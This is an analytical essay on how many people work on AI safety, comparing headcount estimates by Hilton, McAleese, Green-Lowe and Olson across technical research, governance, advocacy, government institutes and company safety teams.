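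In other places the method overcounts support staff. The direct total includes academics and may include independent researchers, and the method adds nearly two support staff for each of them. But a professor's grant administrator works for the university, and someone doing research alone on a grant may have no support staff. These errors raise the estimate while the earlier ones lower it, and without a list of actual support staff nobody can say which are larger.

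### A quarter of everyone

Adding the 770 support staff to the 419 direct workers gives 1,189 people. Technical researchers make up 74% of direct workers but only 26% of this larger group. Governance and advocacy workers make up 9% of it, and support staff 65%.

The 26% figure is only as reliable as the support estimate. The technical share stays at 74% with two support workers but falls to 11% with 2,357. Hilton's figures are therefore compatible with technical researchers being either most of the workforce or a small minority, depending almost entirely on the ratio.

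Some readers misunderstood what the direct figure covered. *Summary of 80k's AI problem profile* described Hilton's 400 direct workers as about 400 researchers working directly on AI alignment, which counts policy researchers and advocates as technical staff. The number 300 is also easy to misread because 80,000 Hours used it for two different groups. In August 2022, *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* gave it as the number of people working directly on the whole problem, about two thirds of them technical. After the revision, the career review *AI safety technical research* gave around 300 as the number working on technical approaches alone. Both uses are correct, but a reader comparing the two articles could wrongly conclude that nobody was working on policy any more.

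### Whether a better number would change a decision

Hilton didn't refine the estimate further because the field looked highly neglected either way. The earlier figure of 300 had taken only three or four hours to produce, and raising it to 400 didn't change that conclusion. Hilton also noted that much of the uncertainty was about definitions. The interval was meant to hold "across a distribution of plausible definitions", and more data wouldn't settle which definition to use.

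The exact headcount mostly doesn't matter to someone choosing between AI safety and an unrelated problem. If the value of another worker is inversely proportional to the number already there, going from 200 to 1,000 direct workers cuts that value by a factor of five, and adding 800 support staff to a field of 400 cuts it by a factor of three. But *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem* suggests that work on AI risk could plausibly have 100 times the impact of work on global health. If that is roughly true, a factor of three or five wouldn't change the choice. It could matter in closer comparisons, such as between the top three problems on 80,000 Hours' list, which Todd describes as nearly tied.

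Comparisons with other fields also need to count the same kinds of staff in each field. 80,000 Hours reports that the Nature Conservancy, an environmental charity, has 3,000 to 4,000 employees, and that the World Health Organization has over 8,000. These figures cover all staff, including accountants and office managers, so they should be compared with an all-staff count of AI safety, which in Hilton's figures is three times the direct count.

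80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* adds in a footnote that the Conservancy reports employing over 1,000 scientists. They make up between a quarter and a third of its staff, similar to the share of technical researchers in Hilton's wider total. Their number is also not far above the 600 FTE of technical AI safety work that McAleese counted in 2025. The Conservancy is only one of many environmental organisations, so AI safety is still small by comparison, but the gap is narrower than it appears when all of the Conservancy's staff are compared with AI safety researchers alone.

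Hilton's argument doesn't carry over to the choice of a role. Suppose a programme manager who has already decided to work on AI safety is choosing between retraining as a researcher and staying in management. Reasoning from neglect, the manager would choose the role with fewer people. Hilton's estimate is too uncertain to show which role that is, since support staff could number anywhere from almost none to more than seven for every technical researcher. A better estimate could change the manager's choice, though it wouldn't affect the case for working on AI safety.

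A headcount alone can't show which roles are short of people. Hilton's 800 also combines jobs that few people could switch between, such as payroll and running a research team. 80,000 Hours relies on different evidence when it advises people on roles today. For instance, its *Scaling organisations making AI go well* points to the trouble growing organisations have filling senior management and operations jobs.

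### Later totals from 80,000 Hours

80,000 Hours has replaced the profile that contained Hilton's estimate. The new profile, announced in Qureshi (2025), *New 80,000 Hours problem profile on the risks of power-seeking AI*, focuses on AI systems that might try to take power from humans. It gives totals for the field but no figure for complementary roles.

It compares "about 300 people" in 2022 with McAleese's 1,100 in 2025, a 3.7-fold increase in three years. The increase is only 2.75-fold from Hilton's revised figure of 400. McAleese's definition of non-technical work had also widened by 2025.

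The figure of "over a thousand" full-time workers in 80,000 Hours' article on field-building comes from McAleese's figure of 1,100. The article defines AI safety as any work to reduce catastrophic risk from AI, including policy work.

The same article says the field grew by 3,000% in eight years, from a few dozen people in 2017. To reach 1,100 people with that growth, it would have started with about 35. The article credits its 2017 figure to Todd, who has elsewhere put the number of technical researchers that year at about 30. If the article used that figure, it compares technical researchers in 2017 with all AI safety workers in 2025. If only McAleese's 600 technical FTE were counted for 2025, the field would have grown about 17-fold, little more than half the growth claimed. However, 80,000 Hours itself estimated in 2017 that the field had fewer than 100 people, so the starting point could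 have been higher.

The largest total is "a few thousand", which 80,000 Hours used in February 2026 for people focused on the most important challenges from AI. These include loss of control, extreme concentrations of power, AI-designed weapons and the welfare of AI systems. In its profile on power-seeking AI, 80,000 Hours uses the same phrase for people working on major AI risks, and says that not all of them focus on power-seeking. A researcher who studies whether AI systems can suffer could therefore be among the few thousand without doing technical safety research or trying to prevent an AI takeover.

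80,000 Hours hasn't shown how it arrived at its estimate of a few thousand people. It says it went above McAleese's figure of 1,100 because McAleese included only organisations that explicitly brand themselves as working on AI safety. McAleese's table also includes the European AI Office and the Leverhulme Centre, so that isn't quite accurate, but McAleese did miss many people working elsewhere.

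Counting support staff could produce a similar total even if no researchers were missed. At Hilton's ratio, 1,100 direct workers would have about 2,000 support staff, making about 3,100 people in all. This isn't a serious estimate, because some of the 1,100 may already be support staff and the ratio is probably too high. But "a few thousand" could mean either many more direct workers than McAleese found or roughly the same group plus its support staff. The phrase "focusing their work" on AI risks leaves it unclear whether an accountant at a safety institute qualifies.

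For technical work alone, Todd's newer estimate is that about 1,000 people research AI control and alignment. (Control means keeping an AI system from doing harm even if its goals are bad.) That is two thirds more than McAleese's 600 full-time equivalents, but Todd counts people, so part-time researchers could account for some of the difference. Todd also estimates that only tens of people work directly on AI-enabled concentration of power. He tells readers that by switching careers they could be among the first 10,000 people helping humanity through the transition to advanced AI.

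## How much governance and advocacy work grew after 2023

Non-technical work on AI safety grew quickly between McAleese's two counts, but more slowly than the rise from 86 to 489 FTE suggests. Roughly 60% to 90% of the 403 extra workers seem to reflect real growth. Most of the rest probably already had their jobs by 2022, either at organisations missing from McAleese's first list or in roles that the first count left out. Governments did much of the real hiring.

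### Splitting the increase

McAleese didn't break the increase down. The split below comes from matching the rows of the two published tables.

| Organisations | Number | FTE in 2022 count | FTE in 2025 count | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Founded in 2023 or later | 20 | 0 | 195 | +195 |
| In both lists | 12 | 76 | 166 | +90 |
| Founded by 2022 but only in the later list | 13 | Not counted | 128 | +128 |
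| "Other" row, dropped in 2025 | – | 10 | – | −10 |
| **Total** | **45** | **86** | **489** | **+403** |

The 195 FTE at new organisations are the clearest sign of growth, because those organisations did not exist in 2022. But some of these people had already worked on AI safety elsewhere, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's shift to advocacy added five FTE to non-technical work without adding anyone to the field.

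New organisations' share of FTE in the 2025 table is highest in advocacy (46 of 79). They have half of the governance FTE (111 of 223) and a fifth of the research FTE (32 of 161).

The 128 FTE at older organisations were added mainly because the later count listed more organisations. The largest entries are The Future Society with 18 FTE, the AI Objectives Institute with 16, and the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute with 15 each. All four existed in 2022. McAleese warned at the time that the first count had probably missed some organisations, and that the non-technical estimate was less accurate than the technical one because the work was harder to define.

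McAleese's decision to include advocacy explains little of this part of the increase. Only two of the 13 organisations, with 23 FTE between them, are labelled as advocacy. The other 105 FTE are at governance and research organisations, many of which could have been in the 2022 table if McAleese had come across them.

These 13 organisations must have hired some people after 2022, so wider listing doesn't explain all 128 FTE. If they grew at the same rate as the 12 organisations in both lists, they had about 59 FTE in 2022 and added 69 by 2025. That growth rate is an assumption, but it is more plausible than no growth at all.

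### Growth at the 12 organisations in both lists

These organisations grew by a total of 90 FTE. GovAI added 30, the Leverhulme Centre 21, Epoch AI 16, CSET and Open Philanthropy ten each, and the Future of Life Institute six. Rethink Priorities lost three, and the other five organisations, including OpenAI and DeepMind, have the same figure in both tables.

Some of this increase also comes from wider counting. The Leverhulme Centre barely grew if its 2025 figure should be about six, as its employee's guess implies. Epoch AI's growth is easier to believe. It was new in 2022, and no estimate in the discussion of McAleese's revised table was far from four or five people, so it must have hired a good deal to reach 20 in 2025.

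GovAI has published staff figures that can be used to check the largest increase. According to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), GovAI ended 2025 with 40 full-time staff, up from about 30 in January, and six more people were due to join in January 2026. The total of 40 matches McAleese's estimate, but it includes visiting and operations staff. The research team grew from 11 to 17 people over the year.

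McAleese's 2022 figure of ten for GovAI was a count of researchers. Comparing it with the 2025 research team of 17 suggests growth of seven people in three years, not 30. The number of researchers in 2025 may be higher than 17, because GovAI supported 15 visiting research scholars over the year and it is unclear how many of them the 17 includes. Even so, a substantial part of the apparent growth of 30 comes from comparing researchers in 2022 with all staff in 2025.

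If McAleese's figure of ten was right, GovAI's research team barely grew between 2022 and the start of 2025, then grew by more than half in a year. GovAI also named 11 new operations staff in its report, including two hiring specialists, an office manager and a general counsel, and expected the larger team to let it hire up to 30 more people over the coming years. A count of researchers alone would miss these operations hires.

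GovAI's spending almost doubled in 2025, to $11.9 million, while its full-time staff grew by about a third. Part of the money went on fitting out a new London office, and part on a larger fellowship programme. An estimate of workforce growth based on nonprofit budgets would therefore be too high in GovAI's case.

If GovAI is counted at 17 people and the Leverhulme Centre at six, growth at the 12 organisations is 48 FTE rather than 90. Adding the 195 FTE at new organisations gives 243 FTE of real growth, or 60% of the increase between the two counts. A more generous estimate uses the full 90 FTE and also includes the 69 FTE that older, newly listed organisations may have gained since 2022, which raises the total to 354 FTE, or 88% of the increase.

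GovAI's fellowship may have trained a noticeable share of the new workers. It had about 36 fellows in 2024, and about 60% of GovAI's alumni have a longer-term role in AI governance a year after finishing. At that rate, about 22 of the 2024 fellows would have such a role by the end of 2025, compared with the 80 to 120 non-technical FTE the field gained each year on the estimates above. However, some of the fellows probably worked in governance before they arrived.

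### Several growth rates

The headline totals rose from 86 FTE in 2022 to 489 three years later, or 78% a year. This rate is too high because the 2022 total leaves out the 13 older organisations. The 12 organisations in both lists grew 30% a year, or 18% with the lower figures for GovAI and the Leverhulme Centre. These rates are too low for the field as a whole because they leave out new organisations, which account for most of the real growth.

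A better range for real growth is 30% to 54% a year. The cautious estimate of 30% is based on 204 FTE at the 25 older organisations in 2022 and a corrected total of 447 in 2025. The generous estimate of 54% is based on 135 FTE at the older organisations and a total of 489.

McAleese also gives a growth rate of about 30% a year for non-technical work, which matches the rate for the 12 organisations only by coincidence. McAleese fitted a straight line to the years 2010 to 2025, and a straight line has no single percentage growth rate. The 30% is probably an average over the whole period, since the table implies ten non-technical FTE in 2010, and growth from 10 to 489 in 15 years averages 30% a year.

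The starting figure of ten FTE in 2010 is an artefact of the method, which projects DeepMind's 2025 figure back to its founding. If DeepMind had employed one person on AI governance in 2010, which may be generous, average growth would have been 51% a year instead of 30%. We can therefore infer little from the average about growth after 2023.

Technical work can be put through the same comparisons.

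| Measure | Non-technical growth per year | Technical growth per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Totals in the two counts, 2022 to 2025 | 78% | 30% |
| Organisations in both lists and still active | 30% | 10% |
| 2025 sizes projected back to 2022 by founding date | 18% | 16% |
| McAleese's rate for 2010 to 2025 | About 30% | 21% |

Non-technical work grew faster on every measure, by between 2 and 48 percentage points. The second row compares 12 non-technical organisations with 17 technical ones, whose combined staff rose from 167 to 223 FTE. It probably exaggerates the difference, since the non-technical figures include the doubtful growth at GovAI and the Leverhulme Centre. With the lower figures for those two, the rates are 18% for non-technical organisations and 10% for technical ones.

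The fitted technical growth rate of 21% is lower than the 28% McAleese calculated in 2022, but growth didn't necessarily slow, because the 2025 model starts each organisation at full size, which makes later growth look slower. The 2022 model predicted 484 technical FTE for 2025, about 20% below the 604 McAleese counted.

### Why governance could seem to be growing more slowly

One commenter on the 2025 study drew the opposite conclusion, that governance seemed to be growing even more slowly than technical safety, including in the last three years. The charts make this conclusion easy to reach because McAleese fitted an exponential curve to technical work and a straight line to non-technical work. A straight line fitted to the non-technical table rises by about 33 FTE a year, only 7% of the 2025 total. A reader who took the fitted shapes as forecasts would expect technical work to pull further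 ahead.

Technical work also gained more people in absolute terms. Under McAleese's assumption about organisation sizes, technical work grew from 386 FTE in 2022 to 604 in 2025, a gain of 218, while non-technical work grew from 294 to 489, a gain of 195. In percentage terms, non-technical work grew faster, by 66% compared with 56%. An early version of the post gave percentage growth rates only for technical work, which would have made this difference harder to notice.

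The fitted line also hides a change around 2023, when McAleese saw non-technical growth speed up. Organisations founded in 2022 have 41 FTE in the table. Those founded in 2023 have 88, and those founded in 2024 have 96. (The figure for 2025 is only 11, but McAleese's data stop in September and new organisations take time to find.)

Almost all of the acceleration comes from public bodies. Without them, the figures are 41 FTE for 2022, 53 for 2023 and 41 for 2024. New nonprofits kept appearing at about the earlier rate, measured by their present size, while governments began to set up institutes. Staff are counted under the year their organisation started rather than the year they joined, so the figures miss any surge of hiring at older nonprofits.

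A count not included in the tables shows a sharper rise. McAleese found 45 researchers with the tag "AI governance" on Google Scholar in 2022 and over 300 in 2025, an increase of about 88% a year. Researchers choose their own tags, so some of the increase may come from people who already studied AI law or ethics and adopted a more fashionable name for it. The tag also covers work unrelated to catastrophic risk. The count is therefore better evidence of growing academic interest in AI governance than of the size of the AI safety workforce.

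Still, the tag points to people the 2025 count missed. If about eight in 45 researchers worked outside the listed organisations, as in 2022, there would be more than 50 of these researchers. Restoring the "other" row to include them could raise the total by about a tenth.

### Government institutes

Of the 195 FTE at new organisations, 85 are at three public bodies: 50 at the European AI Office, 25 at the UK AI Security Institute and ten at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Two Chinese organisations with official backing add another 15, for a total of 100. Official statements and press coverage make it possible to check McAleese's estimates for the three Western bodies, but not for most of the nonprofits in the table.

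The British institute began with a meeting at Downing Street in 2023 between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak announced it that November at an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article from May, reports that it has roughly 100 staff, drawn from the intelligence agencies, academia and technology companies. They test AI models for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

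AISI, as the institute is known, gives a larger figure on its website, which lists more than 100 technical staff plus separate teams for policy, operations and strategy. If that is right, the total must be well above 100, and the newspaper may have counted only the technical staff.

McAleese split the institute between the two tables, with 50 FTE in the technical one and 25 in the non-technical one. The technical estimate now looks far too low, although the institute may have grown since September 2025. The non-technical estimate is harder to judge. IFP, a US think tank, modelled the American centre's staffing with six to ten technical staff for each support worker, a ratio it said was in line with AISI and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. At that ratio, an institute with 100 technical staff would have 10 to 17 people in leadership, operations and other support. This excludes policy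 staff, so 25 is a reasonable guess for the non-technical total.

IFP's range implies 0.1 to 0.17 support workers per technical worker, far below Hilton's average of about 1.8 per direct worker. Government testing bodies may need fewer support staff of their own because they can rely on their parent departments, but METR has no parent department. The comparison is another reason to think Hilton's estimate was too high, at least for organisations that mainly do technical work.

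The European AI Office is the hardest of the three to count. The European Commission launched it in June 2024, and its main task is to implement the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. A year later it had more than 100 experts, according to data.europa.eu's *The European AI Office*. In 2026 the Commission told a member of the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*).

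McAleese's 50 was therefore no more than half of the office's staff at the time. Leaving out the rest makes sense for a count of AI safety workers. The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists six units, and only two, "AI Safety" and "Regulation and Compliance", have names that suggest work on risk or enforcement. The others deal with robotics, innovation policy, health, and AI for the public good. The office's staff include lawyers, economists and administrative assistants as well as technology specialists.

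A narrower count would include only the safety unit. Most of its staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, so perhaps 20 at most would count as non-technical by training. Nearly all of them might count if they were classified by their work instead. A security engineer who checks whether a company complies with the AI Act is helping to administer a rule, which is governance work, even if the job requires the same skills as technical research.

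The office has continued to grow. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported that the Commission added 38 people to monitor AI companies when it gained its enforcement powers at the beginning of August 2026. If none of them were among the 140, the office now has about 180 staff. But *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarised a New York Times report from late September that still put the safety unit at about 40. The new staff may work in another unit, or the newspaper may have used the earlier figure.

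The European AI Office could add from about 20 to 180 people to the non-technical total, depending on the counting rule. The difference of 160 is twice the number of FTE at all the advocacy organisations in McAleese's table combined.

The US centre is much smaller. It started in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, describes it as "tiny", with a budget of $10 million a year, no permanent leader and recent departures. The report gives no headcount, but the budget roughly limits how many people the centre can employ.

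IFP put the full cost of one employee at about $350,000 a year, and added allowances for other overheads, contracts and computing. At those rates, $10 million would pay for about 22 people. IFP also counted half of a two-year, $10 million loan from another federal fund, which brought the centre's budget for the 2026 fiscal year to $15 million, enough for about 33 people. These are estimates of how many people the centre could afford, and it may employ fewer.

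McAleese's figure of ten FTE is within that limit, but all ten are in the non-technical table, although much of the centre's work is testing AI models. If McAleese had divided the centre's staff in the same proportion as the British institute's, about seven of the ten would have been counted as technical. The choice makes little difference to the field's total, but the number of governance workers in such a table depends heavily on whether testing models for a government is classed as technical work.

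Further growth at the US centre depends on Congress. NIST, which houses the centre, sets out a plan in *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) to raise the centre's funding from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal year 2027. Under IFP's cost assumptions, the larger budget could pay for about 60 people.

Pay has made hiring difficult in Europe too. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found job advertisements with salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, when the office still had no head of its safety unit. AISI pays staff below senior leadership up to £145,000, and The Star reports that many AISI staff turned down far larger offers from AI companies.

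McAleese's 2025 count also has no rows for the institutes that Canada, France, India, Japan and Singapore have formed, which are similar to the British one. Any staff at these institutes would add to the public-sector share of the growth, which is 100 FTE in the table. Australia's institute has no row either, but it opened only in 2026, after the count.

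## Policy researchers, advocates and company policy staff

The 223 FTE that McAleese labelled as governance include officials who enforce the EU's AI Act and academics who write about what such laws should contain. These jobs have little in common, and the field can be short of people for one and have plenty for the other.

Suppose a legislature is considering a bill that would make companies test AI models before release. A policy researcher wrote the paper about which tests would be useful. A lobbyist takes the proposal to legislators and their staff, while a campaigner organises voters to phone the same offices. An AI company's representative asks legislators to push back the deadline or drop the bill. If the bill passes, an official will write the detailed rules and check that companies follow them. A count of governance workers could include all five people or only the researcher.

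More researchers won't help much if a bill has stalled because nobody has met the committee's staff, and more lobbyists won't help if the ones who already have meetings lack workable text to hand over.

### Green-Lowe's count of researchers and advocates

In 2025, Jason Green-Lowe, who ran a Washington advocacy group called the Center for AI Policy, estimated that the US had 202.5 FTE governance researchers and 55.75 FTE advocates, or 3.6 researchers for each advocate. The estimate appears in *An Activist View of AI Governance*, a series of forum posts arguing that funding should move from governance research to advocacy.

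The figures come mainly from organisations' public websites and partly from LinkedIn. Green-Lowe sorted people by job title, so a "fellow" or "policy analyst" counted as a researcher and a "communications director" as an advocate. Managers counted according to what their staff did. The estimate leaves out government employees, technical researchers, most professors and students, and organisations that mainly do field-building or fundraising.

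Green-Lowe also divided operations staff and fundraisers between researchers and advocates, in proportion to each organisation's work. An institute with ten policy researchers, two lobbyists and six operations staff would therefore be counted as having 15 researchers and three advocates. The ratio is still five to one, but five of the 15 researchers and one of the three advocates are operations staff.

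This may have inflated the research total considerably. Green-Lowe credited GovAI with 32 FTE in research positions, although its research team had only 11 people at the start of 2025. GovAI is British, so it is not in the US figures. The advocacy figure includes support staff too, so the ratio is more reliable than either total.

Nobody can check the estimate row by row, because Green-Lowe kept the list of names and organisations private. Some groups prefer not to be known as AI safety organisations, and Green-Lowe expected a published list to distract from the argument.

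Two of the omissions are large enough to change the ratio noticeably. Green-Lowe left out Epoch AI's 22 staff to keep the estimate conservative. The estimate also excludes the ten people at the Center for AI Policy, because most of the field's institutional funders had turned the group down and Green-Lowe expected its staff to need jobs elsewhere. Adding Epoch's staff as researchers raises the ratio to 4.0, and adding the Center's staff as advocates lowers it to 3.1. Adding both groups gives a ratio of 3.4.

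McAleese's table in *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* lists 384 FTE at governance and research organisations and 79 at advocacy organisations, a ratio of 4.9 to one. The ratio falls to 3.6 to one without the 100 FTE at public bodies, which Green-Lowe would have excluded. The exact match with Green-Lowe's ratio is partly luck, because McAleese covered the whole world and labelled organisations rather than people, but advocates make up a little over a fifth of the non-government total in both counts.

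Some researchers also do advocacy. Green-Lowe accounted for this by assuming that each researcher spends 10% of their time on it and is half as effective per hour as a professional advocate. That lowers the ratio of research to advocacy to about 2.8. For the field to spend equal hours on both, researchers would have to spend about 36% of their time on advocacy.

Other writers have since applied this figure too broadly. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* gives about 3.6 researchers per advocate "in US AI safety", but Green-Lowe counted only governance, and including technical researchers would make the ratio much higher. The estimate also dates from spring 2025, so it can't show the balance at the end of 2026.

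### Whether the balance is wrong

Having more researchers than advocates isn't necessarily a mistake. Green-Lowe argues that it is, starting from the claim that AI developers have bad incentives that only political action will change. On this view, some kinds of work help change those incentives more directly than others.

| Steps from the goal | Kind of work | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Making and enforcing rules | Legislators, regulators, judges |
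| 1 | Political pressure | Meeting officials, open letters, lawsuits |
| 2 | Drafting | Model laws, treaties, industry standards; polling |
| 3 | Commentary | Arguing over where a bill should set a threshold |
| 4 | Theory | Listing the risks and benefits of open models |

Work further down the table helps only by making the work above it more effective, so its value depends on how many people are doing that work. A building site with 1,000 workers can use a full-time surveyor, but if there are only two workers, both should be putting up walls. Green-Lowe thought that most governance research was three or four steps away, and that there were too few advocates, fewer than 60, to use it. Drafting might deserve 10% or 20% of the field.

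Green-Lowe also described the value of governance work as roughly Q × P, where Q is the quality of the field's ideas and P is the power of its advocacy. If each is proportional to the number of people working on it, 202.5 researchers and 55.75 advocates give a product of about 11,300. Splitting the same 258 people equally would give about 16,700, so moving about 73 researchers into advocacy would raise the product by nearly half.

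However, that formula only supports an equal split, and Green-Lowe wanted advocates to outnumber researchers. That is right only if extra research reaches diminishing returns sooner than extra advocacy. This is plausible because a policy paper remains usable for years, while a lobbyist has to start again whenever a legislator leaves office. Green-Lowe also pointed to a backlog of published proposals that nobody had turned into draft laws.

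The weaker part of the argument is the assumption that research has to pass through advocates. A regulator writing rules on model testing can use a paper on the subject directly, as can an employee drafting an AI company's safety policy. The usefulness of research to these readers doesn't depend on the number of lobbyists in Washington. Research also matters more once a law exists, as in the EU, because officials then have to decide what the law's general terms require.

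One reader defended the large share of research by arguing that a field should come up with many more ideas than it writes up as formal policy. Green-Lowe didn't mind having five or ten times as many ideas, but objected to spending five or ten times as long proposing them as drafting them, because having an idea should be quick and turning it into legal text is slow. The remaining disagreement is about how researchers spend their time, which a headcount doesn't record.

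Another objection is that advocacy can do harm, whereas a useless paper mostly wastes its author's time. Clumsy lobbying could tie AI safety to one political party or lock in a bad law. A defeated bill could persuade legislators elsewhere that the case for regulation was weak, as some feared after California's safety bill SB 1047 was vetoed in 2024. Green-Lowe thought that about four hours of training per person would prevent most partisan blunders, and that companies would oppose any serious bill whenever it appeared. The four-hour estimate comes from experience at one small organisation. The point about opposition is more convincing, but it doesn't show that a badly timed bill does no harm.

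The work that advocates left undone is better evidence of a shortage. In December 2024, Green-Lowe met at least five congressional offices that were surprised that existing whistleblower laws don't cover AI developers. The following April, the director of a legislator's district office asked for material explaining what a data centre is. Green-Lowe wrote that all the advocacy groups were skipping useful meetings because they had too few staff. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* adds that industry had seven times as many meetings on AI with the European Commission in 2023 as civil society did.

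These examples suggest that the field needed more advocacy, but they don't show that talent was the bottleneck, since the limit may have been money. Money was clearly the limit at Green-Lowe's own group, whose ten trained staff were about to lose their jobs for lack of funding.

Among senior people, a shortage of funding is harder to distinguish from a shortage of talent. Experienced lobbyists often have families and mortgages, so they may turn down a post that depends on a six- or twelve-month grant, although students and recent graduates will accept it. Green-Lowe proposed grants lasting several years and the use of recruitment agencies, which charge about 20% of a new employee's salary. Nobody has published a trial of these measures, but if they filled the posts, the shortage would have been of secure jobs rather than talent.

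### What is known about hiring for policy roles

Governance organisations publish almost nothing about which posts they struggle to fill. In the fullest public account, from 2023, think tanks, nonprofits and AI companies wanted researchers who could develop a research agenda, and some company teams also wanted people to put policies into practice. Newer evidence, most of it unpublished, points to demand for experienced political operators and for people who combine technical and policy knowledge, such as someone who can judge whether a safety test works and knows how an agency writes a regulation.

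A worldwide total doesn't show how few candidates can fill a particular post. US policy work usually requires living in Washington or spending long periods there, and EU policy work usually requires being in Brussels. Some public jobs require citizenship or a security clearance, so a British chip expert with ten years' experience may have the skills a US agency needs but be unable to apply. Other public jobs require a degree in law or public policy.

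Many more people are preparing to enter the field. Roughly 15 to 20 fellowships train people for AI governance and policy work, and several hundred fellows plausibly finish them each year. McAleese's totals for non-technical work rose by about 133 FTE a year between 2022 and 2025, partly because the later count was broader. Even if all of that increase were new jobs, 500 fellows finishing in a year would mean nearly four for each new job.

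That comparison overstates the surplus. Some fellows attend more than one programme, others replace people who leave, and many take government or company jobs that McAleese didn't count. But the comparison helps explain how employers can receive plenty of applications and still lack a senior lobbyist. Someone can learn how a committee works in a three-month fellowship, but building contacts on it can take ten years.

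At least a few of the fellowships left places unfilled despite receiving many applications. Their organisers may have found too few applicants who met the requirements, or they may have rejected good applicants, since selection methods predict job performance only moderately well. Adding training places would not help in either case.

### How many safety staff do AI companies employ?

Green-Lowe and McAleese mostly counted people at nonprofits and public bodies. In a March Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) looked at the companies that build the most powerful models. Olson wrote that, as a rough estimate, the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight.

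The figures behind it appear in Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short online summary of the column. The summary gives about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. According to the summary, Olson did not define "safety role" or disclose the counting method. The summary also lists the figures as paywalled, so its account of the method may be incomplete.

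According to the same summary, OpenAI had around 200 safety staff and xAI had two or three. If Olson used those numbers, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had about 170 between them. The 3.4% average is therefore a poor guide to any one company.

McAleese's 2025 tables list 105 FTE at the same four companies: 40 each at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, 25 at OpenAI and none at xAI. Olson's total is about three and a half times as large, and his OpenAI figure is eight times as large. Six months of hiring can't plausibly explain these differences. McAleese's technical figures cover teams working full-time on safety or interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), so they exclude staff who spend only some of their time on safety. Replacing McAleese's company figures with Olson's would raise the estimate for the whole field from 1,100 to nearly 1,370.

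The choice of which roles to count could account for a gap of that size. In a hypothetical company with 1,000 employees, 20 do alignment research and ten try to provoke dangerous behaviour from models before release. Another 40 work in trust and safety, enforcing the rules on how customers use a product, for example by blocking fraud. Six work on policy and four in communications. Safety staff make up 2% of the company if only the alignment researchers count. Adding the testers raises the share to 3%, adding trust and safety raises it to 7%, and adding policy and communications raises it to 8%.

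Trust-and-safety staff belong in a count made for Olson's purpose, because the concerns in Olson's column include errors and harm to users' mental health, and these staff deal with users in distress. Most of them would fall outside McAleese's definition of AI safety, which covers existential risk, except those who stop people from using a model to design weapons.

Company policy staff don't fit neatly into either definition, because employees with "policy" in their job titles might do very different work. One who writes the company's rules on when to release a model does governance work by any ordinary standard, but helping to sell the model to a defence ministry isn't governance work. The case for counting press officers is weaker. Advocacy includes public communication, but a company's press office mostly promotes its products and answers criticism, and explaining a safety test to journalists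 doesn't make the model any safer.

The percentage also depends on the total number of employees. Epoch AI analysed job advertisements and found that sales and related roles rose from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's openings over a year, and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. Suppose the imaginary company hires 300 salespeople and nobody else. Its 30 researchers and testers would fall from 3% of staff to 2.3%, even though no more people are building stronger models. Comparing the number of safety researchers with the number of other researchers would better test Olson's claim that companies put far more into capability than into safety.

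### When a company lobbyist opposes a safety bill

The number of advocates can depend heavily on whether company lobbyists are included. OpenAI had 18 federal lobbyists in 2024, by Green-Lowe's count, and that year it opposed SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed. Adding all 18 to Green-Lowe's 55.75 advocates would raise the total by about a third and lower the ratio of researchers to advocates from 3.6 to 2.7.

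Applying the same rule to other technology companies would reverse the ratio of researchers to advocates. Green-Lowe counted 126 federal lobbyists at Amazon, 90 at Alphabet and 65 at Meta. Including them and OpenAI's 18 would bring the US total to 355 AI governance advocates, far more than its 202.5 researchers. The shortage of advocates would disappear from the count, but safety groups would have no more help than before.

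The 299 lobbyists do less than 299 FTE of work on AI rules. Most would have jobs even if nobody proposed a safety bill, since the companies also lobby about copyright, privacy and electricity. A reader of Green-Lowe's posts pointed out that outside lobbyists usually have many clients, and that firms often register anyone who does outreach on a project. If each of OpenAI's 18 lobbyists spent a fifth of the week on the company's business, and half of that time on safety rules, their work on safety rules would total 1.8 FTE. Green-Lowe replied that the 299 figure was meant to show how many people might notice a bill, not how much influence they had.

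The same reader raised a harder case, in which several lobbyists at one firm represented both OpenAI and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a safety advocacy group, in 2024. A table with one row per person has no sensible category for them. A record of their hours could work if it also showed which bill each meeting concerned and which side the client took.

The case for counting company lobbyists is that they do governance work, as this field defines it. They help shape rules for AI, and they may improve some bills, since people who know how a company tests its models can spot a requirement that wouldn't work. A lobbyist who opposes one bill may support other regulation, and staff may not share their employer's position. Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's*, reported that political giving by OpenAI's workers aligned with Anthropic's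 rather than with that of their own leadership. Someone who takes a policy job at OpenAI to argue for stricter rules from the inside would meet BlueDot's test of "work motivated by AI safety".

The case against counting company policy staff is that people count the AI safety workforce mainly to learn how much effort goes into reducing the risk. A lobbyist who spends a month trying to defeat a testing requirement adds nothing to that effort, whatever their private beliefs, unless the requirement would have done harm. This is an old complaint. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* objects that 80,000 Hours' job board listed posts at OpenAI and Anthropic under AI safety, although some looked like lobbying or engineering support.

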